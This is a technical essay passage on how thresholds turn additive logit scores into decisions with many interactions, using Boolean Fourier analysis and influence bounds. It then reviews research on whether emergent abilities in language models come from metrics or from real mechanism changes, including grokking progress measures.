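Five numbers describe the logit difference, but describing the decision takes all sixteen. The heads don't interact in the logit difference, yet in the decision their four-way interaction is as large as the effect of any single head. Single heads account for 65% of the decision's weight, excluding the constant.

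The probability is also a non-linear function of the score, yet single heads account for 99% of its weight, again excluding the constant. So most of the interactions come from the sharpness of the threshold. The softmax adds few here because the logit differences stay between −2.0 and +1.2, where the logistic curve is fairly straight. If the logit differences were ten times as large, as when sampling at a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities would be close to 0 or 1 and their expansion would look much more like the decision's.

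### Majority votes

The number of interactions grows quickly with the number of inputs. Consider a majority vote with $n$ inputs, where $n$ is odd. Flipping $x_1$ changes the vote only if the other $n - 1$ inputs are tied, which has probability

$$c_n = \binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2} \Big/ 2^{\,n-1} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} .$$

The coefficient of $x_1$ is also $c_n$. When the other inputs are tied, the vote equals $x_1$. Otherwise $x_1$ doesn't affect the vote, so the cases $x_1 = +1$ and $x_1 = -1$ cancel. The weight at degree 1 is therefore $n c_n^2$, which approaches $2/\pi$, or about 64%, as $n$ grows.

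The same argument gives the coefficient of the product of all $n$ inputs. The untied cases cancel again, and in the tied cases the vote times the product is always +1 or always −1, depending on $n$. This coefficient also has absolute value $c_n$, so the vote has full degree $n$. Every product of an odd number of inputs has a non-zero coefficient, and there are $2^{n-1}$ such products.

| Inputs | Influence of each input | Weight at degree 1 | Terms in the score | Terms in the decision |
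|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 75.0% | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 70.3% | 5 | 16 |
| 11 | 0.246 | 66.6% | 11 | 1,024 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 64.0% | 101 | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |

The remaining 36% of the weight is spread thinly over higher degrees. When $n$ is much larger than $k$, the weight above degree $k$ is about $0.5/\sqrt{k}$. Accounting for 95% of the weight therefore requires interactions among up to about 100 inputs, and 1,000 features have about $6 \times 10^{139}$ different products of exactly 100 features.

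The vote is simpler than this makes it look. The terms of degree 1 add up to $c_n(x_1 + \dots + x_n)$, which has the same sign as the score, so keeping only those terms and applying the threshold again gets every vote right, even though they carry only 64% of the weight. The higher terms contain no extra mechanism. A polynomial needs them to be flat at +1 and −1, just as it needed the cubic term for three inputs.

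Most votes aren't close. With 101 inputs, 15.8% of all possible votes split 51 to 50, and flipping any of the 51 inputs on the winning side reverses the result. In the other 84.2%, no single flip changes it. *Estimates for the Boolean Surface Area of Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Chang, Slote and colleagues, 2026) proves that all decisions with low-degree scores are likewise very sensitive in only a small share of cases. For a score of fixed degree, the share of cases in which at least $m$ inputs could each reverse the decision is at most of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, apart from a power of $\log m$.

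### What stays simple

Among all decisions with a linear score, the majority vote has the largest total influence. In *On Graphs and the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture for d = 2*, Kim, Maldonado and Wellens (2017) give this influence as $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ plus a bounded correction for $n$ inputs. Parity, the product of all the inputs, has a total influence of $n$. For 101 inputs, the total influence is about 8 for the majority vote and 101 for parity.

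The mathematician Yuval Peres showed in 2004 that the noise sensitivity of any decision with a linear score is at most of order $\sqrt{\delta}$. The argument is short. Sort the inputs at random into $m = 1/\delta$ blocks, choose one block at random, and flip everything in it. Each input then flips with probability $\delta$, independently of the others. Now treat each block as a single switch, so that the decision is a linear threshold function of $m$ switches. Its total influence is at most about $\sqrt{2m/\pi}$, so flipping one switch at random changes the decision with probability at most about

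$$\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\frac{2m}{\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\delta} .$$

The bound does not depend on the number of inputs or their weights, and at $\delta = 0.01$ it is 8%. At that noise level, a majority vote of 101 inputs changes about 5% of the time, while the parity of the same inputs changes 43.5% of the time.

A bound on noise sensitivity also limits the weight at high degrees. At $\delta = 1/k$, a term of degree $k$ or more keeps at most $e^{-2}$ of its weight in the noise formula, so the total weight at degree $k$ and above is at most 2.32 times $\text{NS}_{1/k}$. For a thresholded linear score, this total is at most of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, the same rate as for the majority vote. So even when a threshold creates very many interactions from a sum, most of their weight is at low degrees.

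### Scores that already contain interactions

A score may contain products, such as a term for two features that matter only together. Let $d$ be the score's degree. Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial conjectured in the early 1990s that a symmetric decision has the largest total influence. This decision depends only on how many inputs are +1, and it changes sign $d$ times around the middle. Its total influence is about $0.8\,d\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ is much larger than $d^2$.

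For many years, nobody could prove anything close to this for $d$ above 1. In 2009, Diakonikolas and colleagues, in the paper above, and Harsha, Klivans and Meka, in *Bounding the Sensitivity of Polynomial Threshold Functions*, independently found the first useful bounds. Both groups started with inputs that follow a bell curve instead of inputs that are only +1 or −1. With bell-curve inputs, the score is rarely very close to zero, and a small change in the inputs rarely moves it far, so its sign rarely changes. They then extended the result to ±1 inputs. This step works only if no single input dominates the score, so they handled dominant inputs separately by fixing their values.

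*The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture* (Kane, 2012) proves a bound with the conjectured power of $n$ but with extra logarithmic factors. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI released a preprint that, according to Chang and colleagues, removes those factors.

| Source | Bound on total influence | Power of $n$ for $d = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harsha and colleagues | $2^{O(d)}\, n^{1 - 1/(4d+6)}$ | 0.93 |
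| Diakonikolas and colleagues | $2^{O(d)} \log n \cdot n^{1 - 1/(4d+2)}$ | 0.90, with a logarithm |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, by another method | $2\, n^{1 - 1/2^d}$ | 0.75 |
| Kane | $\sqrt{n}\,(\log n)^{O(d \log d)}\, 2^{O(d^2 \log d)}$ | 0.50, with logarithms |
| OpenAI | $8d\sqrt{n}$ | 0.50 |

The original conjecture is false. Kim and colleagues found a quadratic score whose decision has higher total influence than the symmetric one for every odd $n \ge 5$, though only by a factor of about $1 + 1/(8n)$, or 0.1% for 101 inputs. Brynmor Chapman's *The Gotsman-Linial Conjecture is False* (2018) refutes the original conjecture for almost all $d$ and $n$, and confirms it in many of the remaining cases. Neither result affects the weaker claim that total influence is at most a constant times $d\sqrt{n}$, which OpenAI's preprint proves. The preprint is very new, but Grebennikov, and Chang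 and colleagues, both treat its result as established.

Grebennikov's own theorem is about a different decision, whether a score is exactly zero, as in "exactly 50 of these 100 inputs are +1". He shows that its total influence, as a probability, is at most about $2.5\,d\sqrt{n}$, and gives an example that comes within a factor of about 1.6 of this bound. GPT-6 Pro, an OpenAI model, found the proof, and Grebennikov checked and rewrote it. The proof represents multiplication by a function as a matrix whose entries are the function's Fourier coefficients. For a ratio of two low-degree polynomials, large blocks of this matrix have low rank, which bounds the ratio's Fourier weight at high degrees. The decision about zero is a limit of such ratios, so the same bound applies to it.

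Peres's block argument works for scores of any degree, because grouping the inputs does not raise the degree. Chang and colleagues use it to turn OpenAI's bound into a noise sensitivity of at most $8d\sqrt{\delta}$. The $\sqrt{\delta}$ rate cannot be improved, since the majority vote already changes at a rate of that order, but the constant makes the bound weak in practice. The bound on total influence improves on the trivial bound of $n$ only when $n$ exceeds $64d^2$. For a quadratic score with 101 features, the bound is 161, although total influence cannot exceed 101. With a million features, it is 16,000, about ten times the total influence of the symmetric decision.

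The pattern of interactions in a quadratic score can give a better bound. Suppose we can divide the $n$ features into $g$ groups so that no two features in the same group interact. Kim and colleagues observe that if we fix the features outside one group, the score is linear in the features inside it, so the group contributes no more influence than a majority vote over the same number of features. The total influence is therefore at most $\sqrt{g\,n}$. With two groups and a million features, this is about 1,400, whatever the sizes of the coefficients.

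### AND, parity and a vanishing interaction

The majority vote is more complicated than its score, but some other decisions are not.

AND is +1 only when all $n$ inputs are +1. The sign of a linear score, $x_1 + \dots + x_n - (n - 1)$, is enough to compute it. The decision's expansion has full degree, and every coefficient except the constant is $2^{1-n}$. With 11 inputs it has 2,048 terms, but 99.8% of the weight is on the constant. A program that always outputs −1 would be wrong on only one of the 2,048 input combinations, so degree overstates how complicated this decision is on average. Weight could still be misleading if that one combination is important, for example because it is the only one that makes a model write something harmful.

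Parity is the reverse case. As a decision it has a single term, $x_1x_2 \cdots x_n$, and no score of lower degree has the same sign. Suppose a polynomial $p$ of degree below $n$ had the same sign as parity. Then $p$ times parity would be positive for every combination of inputs, so its average would be positive. But every term of $p$ leaves out at least one input, so multiplying it by parity gives an average of zero. The threshold adds no complexity here, because any score with the same sign as parity already has degree $n$, the maximum.

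A threshold can also remove interactions. Take the score

$$x_1 + 0.4\,x_2x_3 \cdots x_n .$$

The product can move the score by at most 0.4, which never reverses the sign of $x_1$, so the decision is $x_1$. This interaction accounts for about 14% of the score's weight but has no effect on the decision. If the coefficient were 1.1 instead of 0.4, the product would always determine the score's sign, and the decision would be the parity of $x_2, \dots, x_n$ and would not depend on $x_1$.

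Here are all four decisions with 11 inputs, counting the constant as a term.

| Decision | Terms in the score | Terms in the decision | Degree of the score | Degree of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 11 | 1,024 | 1 | 11 |
| AND | 12 | 2,048 | 1 | 11 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| $x_1$, with the extra product in the score | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Most decisions, like parity and unlike majority, need a high-degree score. Anthony (2026) proves in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* that, for a random Boolean function on $n$ inputs, the lowest degree of any score with the right sign is almost certainly $n/2$, rounded up or down. For 20 inputs, that means a polynomial of degree 10, which can have up to 616,666 terms. Short scores are therefore rare among all possible decisions. Training doesn't pick decisions at random, so the theorem does not show that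 language models' decisions lack short scores, but anyone who claims that a particular behaviour has a simple score needs evidence.

The structure of a transformer does not provide that evidence. The logit difference is nearly a sum over components, but each component can compute a complicated function of the text. For example, one MLP could compute the parity of 11 features and add the result to the residual stream. The MLP would contribute only one term to the sum, but the logit difference would have degree 11 as a function of the features. The case for scores is stronger when the inputs in the expansion are components that a researcher switches on and off, as with the four heads, than when they are properties of the prompt.

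A short score also helps someone who wants to explain decisions. "The model writes 'Mary' when at least three of these four heads are restored" fully explains a decision and is much shorter than a list of sixteen coefficients, which is needed only if the explanation has to name each interaction separately. But to explain a decision as a threshold on a score, the researcher has to find both the score and the threshold.

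### Rare and related features

The percentages so far assume that every input is +1 half the time, independently of the others. Both conditions hold exactly when a researcher tosses a coin for each head to decide whether to restore it. Features of real text usually don't meet both conditions. For example, the feature "this text is about Paris" is absent from nearly every prompt.

For rare features it is easier to write $b_i = 1$ when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Suppose each is present with probability $p$. The same kind of expansion exists if we replace $x_i$ with

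$$\varphi_i = \frac{b_i - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} ,$$

which has mean 0 and variance 1. At $p = 1/2$ this gives back the ±1 inputs. The degree of a decision is the same for every $p$ between 0 and 1, but the weights can change completely. The table shows where the weight lies for two decisions about three features, leaving out the constant.

| | At least two present, $p$ = 50% | At least two present, $p$ = 1% | At least one present, $p$ = 50% | At least one present, $p$ = 1% |
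|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 75.0% | 3.9% | 42.9% | 99.0% |
| Pairs | 0% | 94.8% | 42.9% | 1.0% |
| All three | 25.0% | 1.3% | 14.3% | less than 0.1% |

"At least two present" is the three-way majority vote. When features are balanced, three quarters of its weight is on single features. When each feature appears in 1% of prompts, nearly all of its weight moves to pairs, because when one feature is present, another is almost never there to push the score over the threshold. The decision is "yes" on only 0.03% of prompts, so it behaves like AND. For "at least one present", the weight moves to single features as features become rare, because two rare features seldom occur together and the decision is almost the same as adding them up.

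When features are rare, how much interaction the threshold adds depends heavily on how many of them it takes to cross it. If one is enough, the threshold adds almost no interaction, but if it takes two, nearly all the variation in the decision comes from interaction. The score is a plain sum in both cases, whatever the value of $p$.

Noise sensitivity also has a different meaning for rare features. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, each present in 1% of prompts, so that a typical prompt has 100 of them. Flipping each feature with probability 1% removes about one of those 100 and adds about 99 others, which nearly doubles the number of features. That is a large change, so a theorem about $\text{NS}_\delta$ doesn't describe what happens when someone rewords a sentence. Grebennikov notes that his results on scores near zero extend to other random inputs that are "not too close to being constant",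 and a feature that is absent 99% of the time is fairly close to constant.

Related features cause a different problem, because some combinations never occur. Suppose every prompt in a set has one or two of three features. With ±1 inputs, the sum $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ is then always +1 or −1, so it equals the majority vote. The cubic term is unnecessary on these prompts, and the decision has no interactions. Over all eight combinations the decision does have an interaction, but only because of the two that never occur here (all three features, or none). Expansions also stop being unique. If two features always appear together, replacing one with the other gives a different formula that fits equally well.

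Ablation can produce the missing combinations, so some of the interactions that a researcher finds with it may never matter on ordinary text.

Features also vary in strength, so treating them as only present or absent may be too crude. The theory handles this better, since Kane had already proved a noise bound of order $d\sqrt{\delta}$ for independent inputs that follow a bell curve. But such inputs are almost never exactly zero, so they resemble rare features even less than coin tosses do.

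### The cost of finding interactions

The number of terms also determines how many experiments a researcher needs. Suppose 101 components contribute additively to a logit difference. The researcher can then find every contribution with 102 runs of the model, one with all the components switched off and 101 with a single component switched on.

Now suppose the researcher records only the decision, which is a majority vote of the components. A natural way to estimate a coefficient is to switch components on and off at random, multiply each decision by the relevant product of inputs, and average. After $N$ runs the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. The coefficient of a single component is 0.08, so a few thousand runs are enough to measure it well. The coefficient of a product of three components is about 0.0008, and the standard error is still that large after about 1.5 million runs. There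 are 166,650 such products, and together they account for 11% of the decision's weight. A search for individually large interactions would find none, although interactions make up 36% of the weight.

The saving from measuring scores depends on the components' effects adding up, and in language models they sometimes don't. In GPT-2 small, for example, the backup heads contribute more when the Name Mover Heads are removed. This interaction is in the score itself, before any threshold is applied, and a researcher who fitted a sum to 102 runs would miss it. To check for such interactions, a researcher can switch off random groups of components and compare the logit difference predicted by the fitted sum with the model's actual logit difference.

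## Whether sudden gains come from the metric or the model

A threshold can also make steady progress look sudden. If each larger model gives the right answer a slightly higher logit than the last, the share of right answers may stay low across many model sizes and then climb steeply. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how many of the sudden gains in language models arise this way.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of sudden gains and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of short sums and products, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to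 280 billion did much better. Size was not the only factor, since on 14 tasks a 62-billion-parameter model called PaLM beat chance while two models more than twice its size did not.

A "jump" in such results can mean three different things:

- The metric jumps. Accuracy, or some other count of right answers, rises abruptly.
- The score jumps. A continuous quantity, such as the probability of the right answer, also changes abruptly.
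- The mechanism jumps. The computation that produces the right answer appears all at once instead of growing by degrees.

The metric can jump when the score does not, and even a jump in the score does not imply that the mechanism changed suddenly.

### Twenty tokens in a row

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes the best-known argument that sudden gains come from the metric. It starts from the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token.

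1. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, for example as $\ell(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$. The exact formula doesn't matter.
2. The probability of a correct token is then $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which rises smoothly towards 1.
3. Suppose the test gives credit only if all $L$ tokens of the answer are correct. If errors are independent, the chance of that is $p^L$.
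4. Suppose the test instead counts wrong tokens. The expected number is $L(1 - p)$, which changes in direct proportion to $p$.

Here are the two ways of scoring a 20-token answer, with a 5-token answer for comparison.

| Chance that each token is correct | All 5 correct | All 20 correct | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.0008 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 2 |
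| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

A model in the top row gets 14 of the 20 tokens right on average, but it has a 92% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, which would make it look unable to do the task at all.

The formula alone, however, gives a gradual curve. Suppose the loss starts at the top row's value and halves with each tenfold increase in model size. The share of fully correct answers then goes from 0.08% to 2.8%, 17%, 41% and 64%, and the rise from 2.8% to 64% takes a thousandfold increase in size. For the curve to look like a jump, the test must also be small, which rounds the low values down to zero, and the models must be few, which leaves gaps in the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues list both as part of their explanation. The largest of the four GPT-3 models they tested is 26 times the size of the next largest, so any change between those two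 sizes will look sudden.

They also say that the independence assumption is false, which can matter a lot. A model that gets every token right in 95% of its answers and every token wrong in the other 5% has $p = 0.95$, but its exact-match score is 95%, not the 36% the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that the model samples its answer. With greedy decoding, exact match applies a threshold at each token and requires every token to pass.

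### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and pictures

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. Token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, fell smoothly on the same outputs. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, in line with $p^L$.

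This is good evidence that GPT-3's arithmetic was improving before exact match showed it. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth, since four points can't rule out an abrupt change between two of them.

They next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests written by many contributors. They measured sharpness with an existing emergence score, which divides the total gain across model sizes by the typical step between sizes (the square root of the median squared step). Five models that score 0, 0, 1, 2 and 50 get an emergence score of 50, while five that score 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50 get 4. By this measure, at most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. Exact String Match and Multiple Choice Grade accounted for over 92% of the cases in a separate, hand-annotated list. The first requires the whole output to be right, and the second requires the right option to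 have the highest probability.

The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two metrics. Nor does it mean that the other 8% survived a change of metric, though later work sometimes cites it that way. Schaeffer and colleagues add that with so many tasks, metrics and model families, some jumps will turn up by chance. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but the figures they multiply, 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families, give 88,000.)

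Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs were available. LaMDA's sudden gains under Multiple Choice Grade disappeared when they measured the same tasks by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes experiments that created jumps on purpose. In one, image-compressing networks of different sizes were trained, and their average reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. But the number of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose suddenly. Requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row had a similar effect. These experiments show that a threshold is enough to create a jump, but not whether one created any particular jump in a language model.

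The paper describes some earlier claims of emergence as mirages but says it has not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, where he said, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the metric explanation as the main challenge to emergence.

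### Less confident but no wiser

Wei and colleagues had already examined the metric's role in 2022, using six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's performance rose suddenly. They plotted the cross-entropy loss for the correct answers. On all six tasks, the loss improved across model sizes at which performance was still no better than chance, as it must if the mirage argument is right.

But two of their other results fit that argument less well. On the three tasks in which the model writes out its answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the model size where exact match began to rise sharply. And on the three written tasks for which they compared several metrics, scores still jumped under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with simulations in which BLEU and one version of ROUGE also change sharply when the error rate per token changes a little,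 so partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth curve.

On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options rose together as models grew, and moved apart only at the size where accuracy began to climb. Wei and colleagues explain that both can rise, even though the options' probabilities must add up to 1, because larger models give fewer extreme probabilities and an average of logarithms is very sensitive to values near zero.

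Two hypothetical models know nothing about a set of four-option questions. The first assigns 97% probability to an option chosen at random and 1% to each of the rest. The second assigns 25% to each option and picks one at random.

| | Accuracy | Average probability of the correct option | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident guesser | 25% | 25% | 1.44 | 3.46 |
| Even guesser | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 1.39 |

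Lower is better in the last two columns. If a family of models moved gradually from the first row to the second, its Brier score and cross-entropy would improve smoothly even though the models had not learned a single answer. A smooth curve in either measure can therefore show that the ability was growing all along only if the scores are also better than guessing would produce.

The logit difference between the correct option and a wrong one does not have this problem, because a model that only becomes less confident has an average difference of zero throughout. On Wei and colleagues' three tasks, the gap between the average log-probabilities corresponds to this difference, and it opened up at about the same size as accuracy did. (One of the tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy.)

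A calculation suggests that a threshold alone can't explain why accuracy stays at chance over a long range of model sizes. Suppose there are two options, and the logit difference in favour of the correct one varies between questions along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. When the average difference is zero, accuracy is 50%. When it is 0.5, accuracy is 60%, an improvement that a test of 1,000 questions would easily detect. If the average difference had grown steadily from the smallest model onwards, accuracy would have grown with it. This reasoning doesn't apply to exact match on long answers, because $p^L$ can be almost zero even when $p$ is well above chance.

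### A loss of 2.2

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps in performance against pre-training loss instead of model size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can beat a larger one trained on less. Pre-training loss is the average cross-entropy on the text that a model learns from. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. All the models learned from the same mixture of English and Chinese text.

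On 12 test sets, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and two sets of math word problems, one in English and one in Chinese), the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

To see if the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The average probability of the correct option began to improve at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier as well, but until the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the value for a model that gives all four options equal probability:

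$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 + 3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 0.75 .$$

They conclude that the early improvement in the Brier score was not an improvement at the task. The two guessers above show the same effect. It weakens the earlier result with LaMDA, where the Brier score was the evidence that emergence had disappeared, but doesn't overturn it, because some of LaMDA's progress may have been real.

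For exam questions, then, the score's slope seems to change along with the metric, but the score doesn't jump. Du and colleagues' formula sets performance to zero above the threshold and lets it rise gradually below. They call this a tipping point, which is fair if the term means a change of slope.

Of the four test sets, the paper applies the continuous measures only to the two sets of exam questions. The $p^L$ explanation is therefore still open for the word problems, which require an exact match. The loss of 2.2 depends on the training text and how it was split into tokens, and the paper warns against comparing it with the loss of models trained on other text. It also can't show whether the models had learned the knowledge needed to answer exam questions at that point or just how to reply in a multiple-choice format.

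### The best wrong answer

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had defined emergent abilities as both sharp and unpredictable. In 2024 they returned to the second property with a larger group. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly a family's score correlated with the amount of computation used in training, and they did this at each stage of the calculation that turns a probability into a mark:

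1. Take the log-probability of the correct option among all tokens in the vocabulary.
2. Convert it into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the available options, so that these add up to 1.
4. Compute the accuracy or the Brier score.

On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. Converting to a probability didn't change the ranking of the models, so rank correlations stayed the same. Dividing that probability by the total for the available options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%. Using accuracy lowered it further, while using the Brier score made little difference.

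Most of the predictability is therefore lost before anyone applies a threshold, because of how probability is spread across the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If a single wrong option has the whole 0.6, the model answers incorrectly. In logits, the correct option leads by 0.69 in the first case and trails by 0.41 in the second. Its probability is the same in both, so forecasting that probability perfectly isn't enough to forecast the decision.

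These shifts don't average out over many questions either. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can affect accuracy only if one of them is close enough to overtake the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as models grow, but that for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for each question, and leave open whether this would work.

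This somewhat changes the lesson of the 2023 paper. Switching from accuracy to the Brier score may remove a sharp rise, but on these benchmarks it does not make performance on a question much easier to predict from compute. The log-probability of the correct option is predictable largely because it leaves out the probabilities of the incorrect options, which also determine the model's answer.

### Two hundred training runs

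Training large models is expensive, so plots of ability against size usually show only one model per size. Readers therefore can't tell whether a change comes from size or from chance. Training starts from random numbers and processes the text in a random order, and the seed that sets both can affect what a model learns.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition, using 200 different seeds at each model size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models solving most of the longer sums and others failing almost completely. As size increased, the share of successful models and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from the low cluster to the high one. The results for many individual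 seeds also jumped as size increased.

A made-up example shows how misleading it can be to train only one model per size. Suppose that a successful model scores 90% and a failed one 0%, and that the chance of success across five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises in equal steps from 9% to 81%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing only zeros at the smaller sizes and only 90s at the larger ones, which looks like emergence. The researcher also has a 41% chance of seeing the score fall at least once as size increases.

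The clusters might still have come from exact match, so Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous error, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. The clusters remained. This counts against the view that continuous measures always smooth out the jumps, because the continuous score still separates the models that learned the task from those that didn't. It counts just as much against the idea that an ability appears at a fixed size, since models of the same size fell into both groups.

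A cluster of successful models appeared abruptly as size increased. No seed succeeded below three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied depth, or below two attention heads per layer when they varied width. They interpret this as the minimum capacity that the task requires. Most models succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

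Training large models hundreds of times was too expensive, so the researchers used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, the smaller model's results formed two clusters, one near 0% accuracy and one at 25% or above. The log-likelihood loss also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster ($p < 0.001$). The ordinary training loss formed only one cluster. At the same proportion of MMLU questions, the larger model reliably scored at about chance or better.

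A score near 0% on four-option questions is far below the 25% expected from guessing. The models in the low cluster had not relearned to answer in the required format, so the clusters differ mainly in whether a model can do that. These were also damaged models being repaired, and ordinary pre-training may behave differently.

In a third experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from training examples that fitted two rules, the correct grammatical one and a simpler one based on word order. Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different results. Six-layer models were more likely to apply one rule consistently, so most seeds scored 100% and some, which had learned the wrong rule, scored 0%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists this kind of clustering across seeds as a discontinuity that remains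 under continuous metrics.

### Before the answers change

None of these studies looked inside the models to see whether the mechanism appeared suddenly. Researchers have done so in other cases, and the best understood is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, learns to handle new ones.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, while its accuracy on the rest remained low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

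The loss on the unseen pairs also stayed high and then dropped, so accuracy and loss both change abruptly here. Replacing accuracy with cross-entropy would not have revealed any progress before the drop. Nanda and colleagues found that progress only by working out how the network adds.

It treats the numbers as positions on a circle. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the logit of each possible answer $c$ is approximately a weighted sum of waves:

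$$z_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a + b - c)\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\} .$$

The waves all peak when $c$ is the correct answer and partly cancel for other values. If each wave has a weight of 1, the correct answer gets a logit of 5 and the next number up gets about −2. This formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

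They could then follow the mechanism during training with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the five frequencies, and it measures how well the mechanism works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss after removing only those five, and it measures how much the network relies on them. Both changed steadily before accuracy on the unseen pairs rose. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the mechanism, and finally lost the memorised parts because training penalised large weights. Accuracy rose suddenly during this last stage, when the mechanism was already in place.

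As with the four attention heads, a mechanism's contribution can be real but too small to change the output. If the mechanism adds 3 to the correct answer's logit but the memorised parts add 5 to a wrong answer's logit, the output is still wrong and the loss is still high.

*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea of looking for such hidden progress to 2022 work by Boaz Barak and colleagues on sparse parities. In this task a network sees many inputs, each +1 or −1, and has to output the product of a few of them without being told which. If the answer is the product of three inputs, a network that uses only two of them is right exactly half the time, because the third reverses the sign as often as not. Its accuracy is no better than guessing, even though it has found two of the three inputs. According to Nanda and colleagues, Barak's group proved that training strengthens the right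 mechanism, and defined a measure that improves smoothly before the network's behaviour changes.

Both are toy tasks, and in both the score jumps while a single network is being trained, whereas Wei and colleagues compared separate networks of different sizes. The results show that a mechanism can grow gradually even when the score changes suddenly, but they don't show that this happens as language models get larger.

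Recent reviews treat the question as partly settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported sudden gains, but cites later studies that found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and in internal representations. It says it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that anyone claiming emergence try a continuous score, vary the prompts and question difficulty, and look for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

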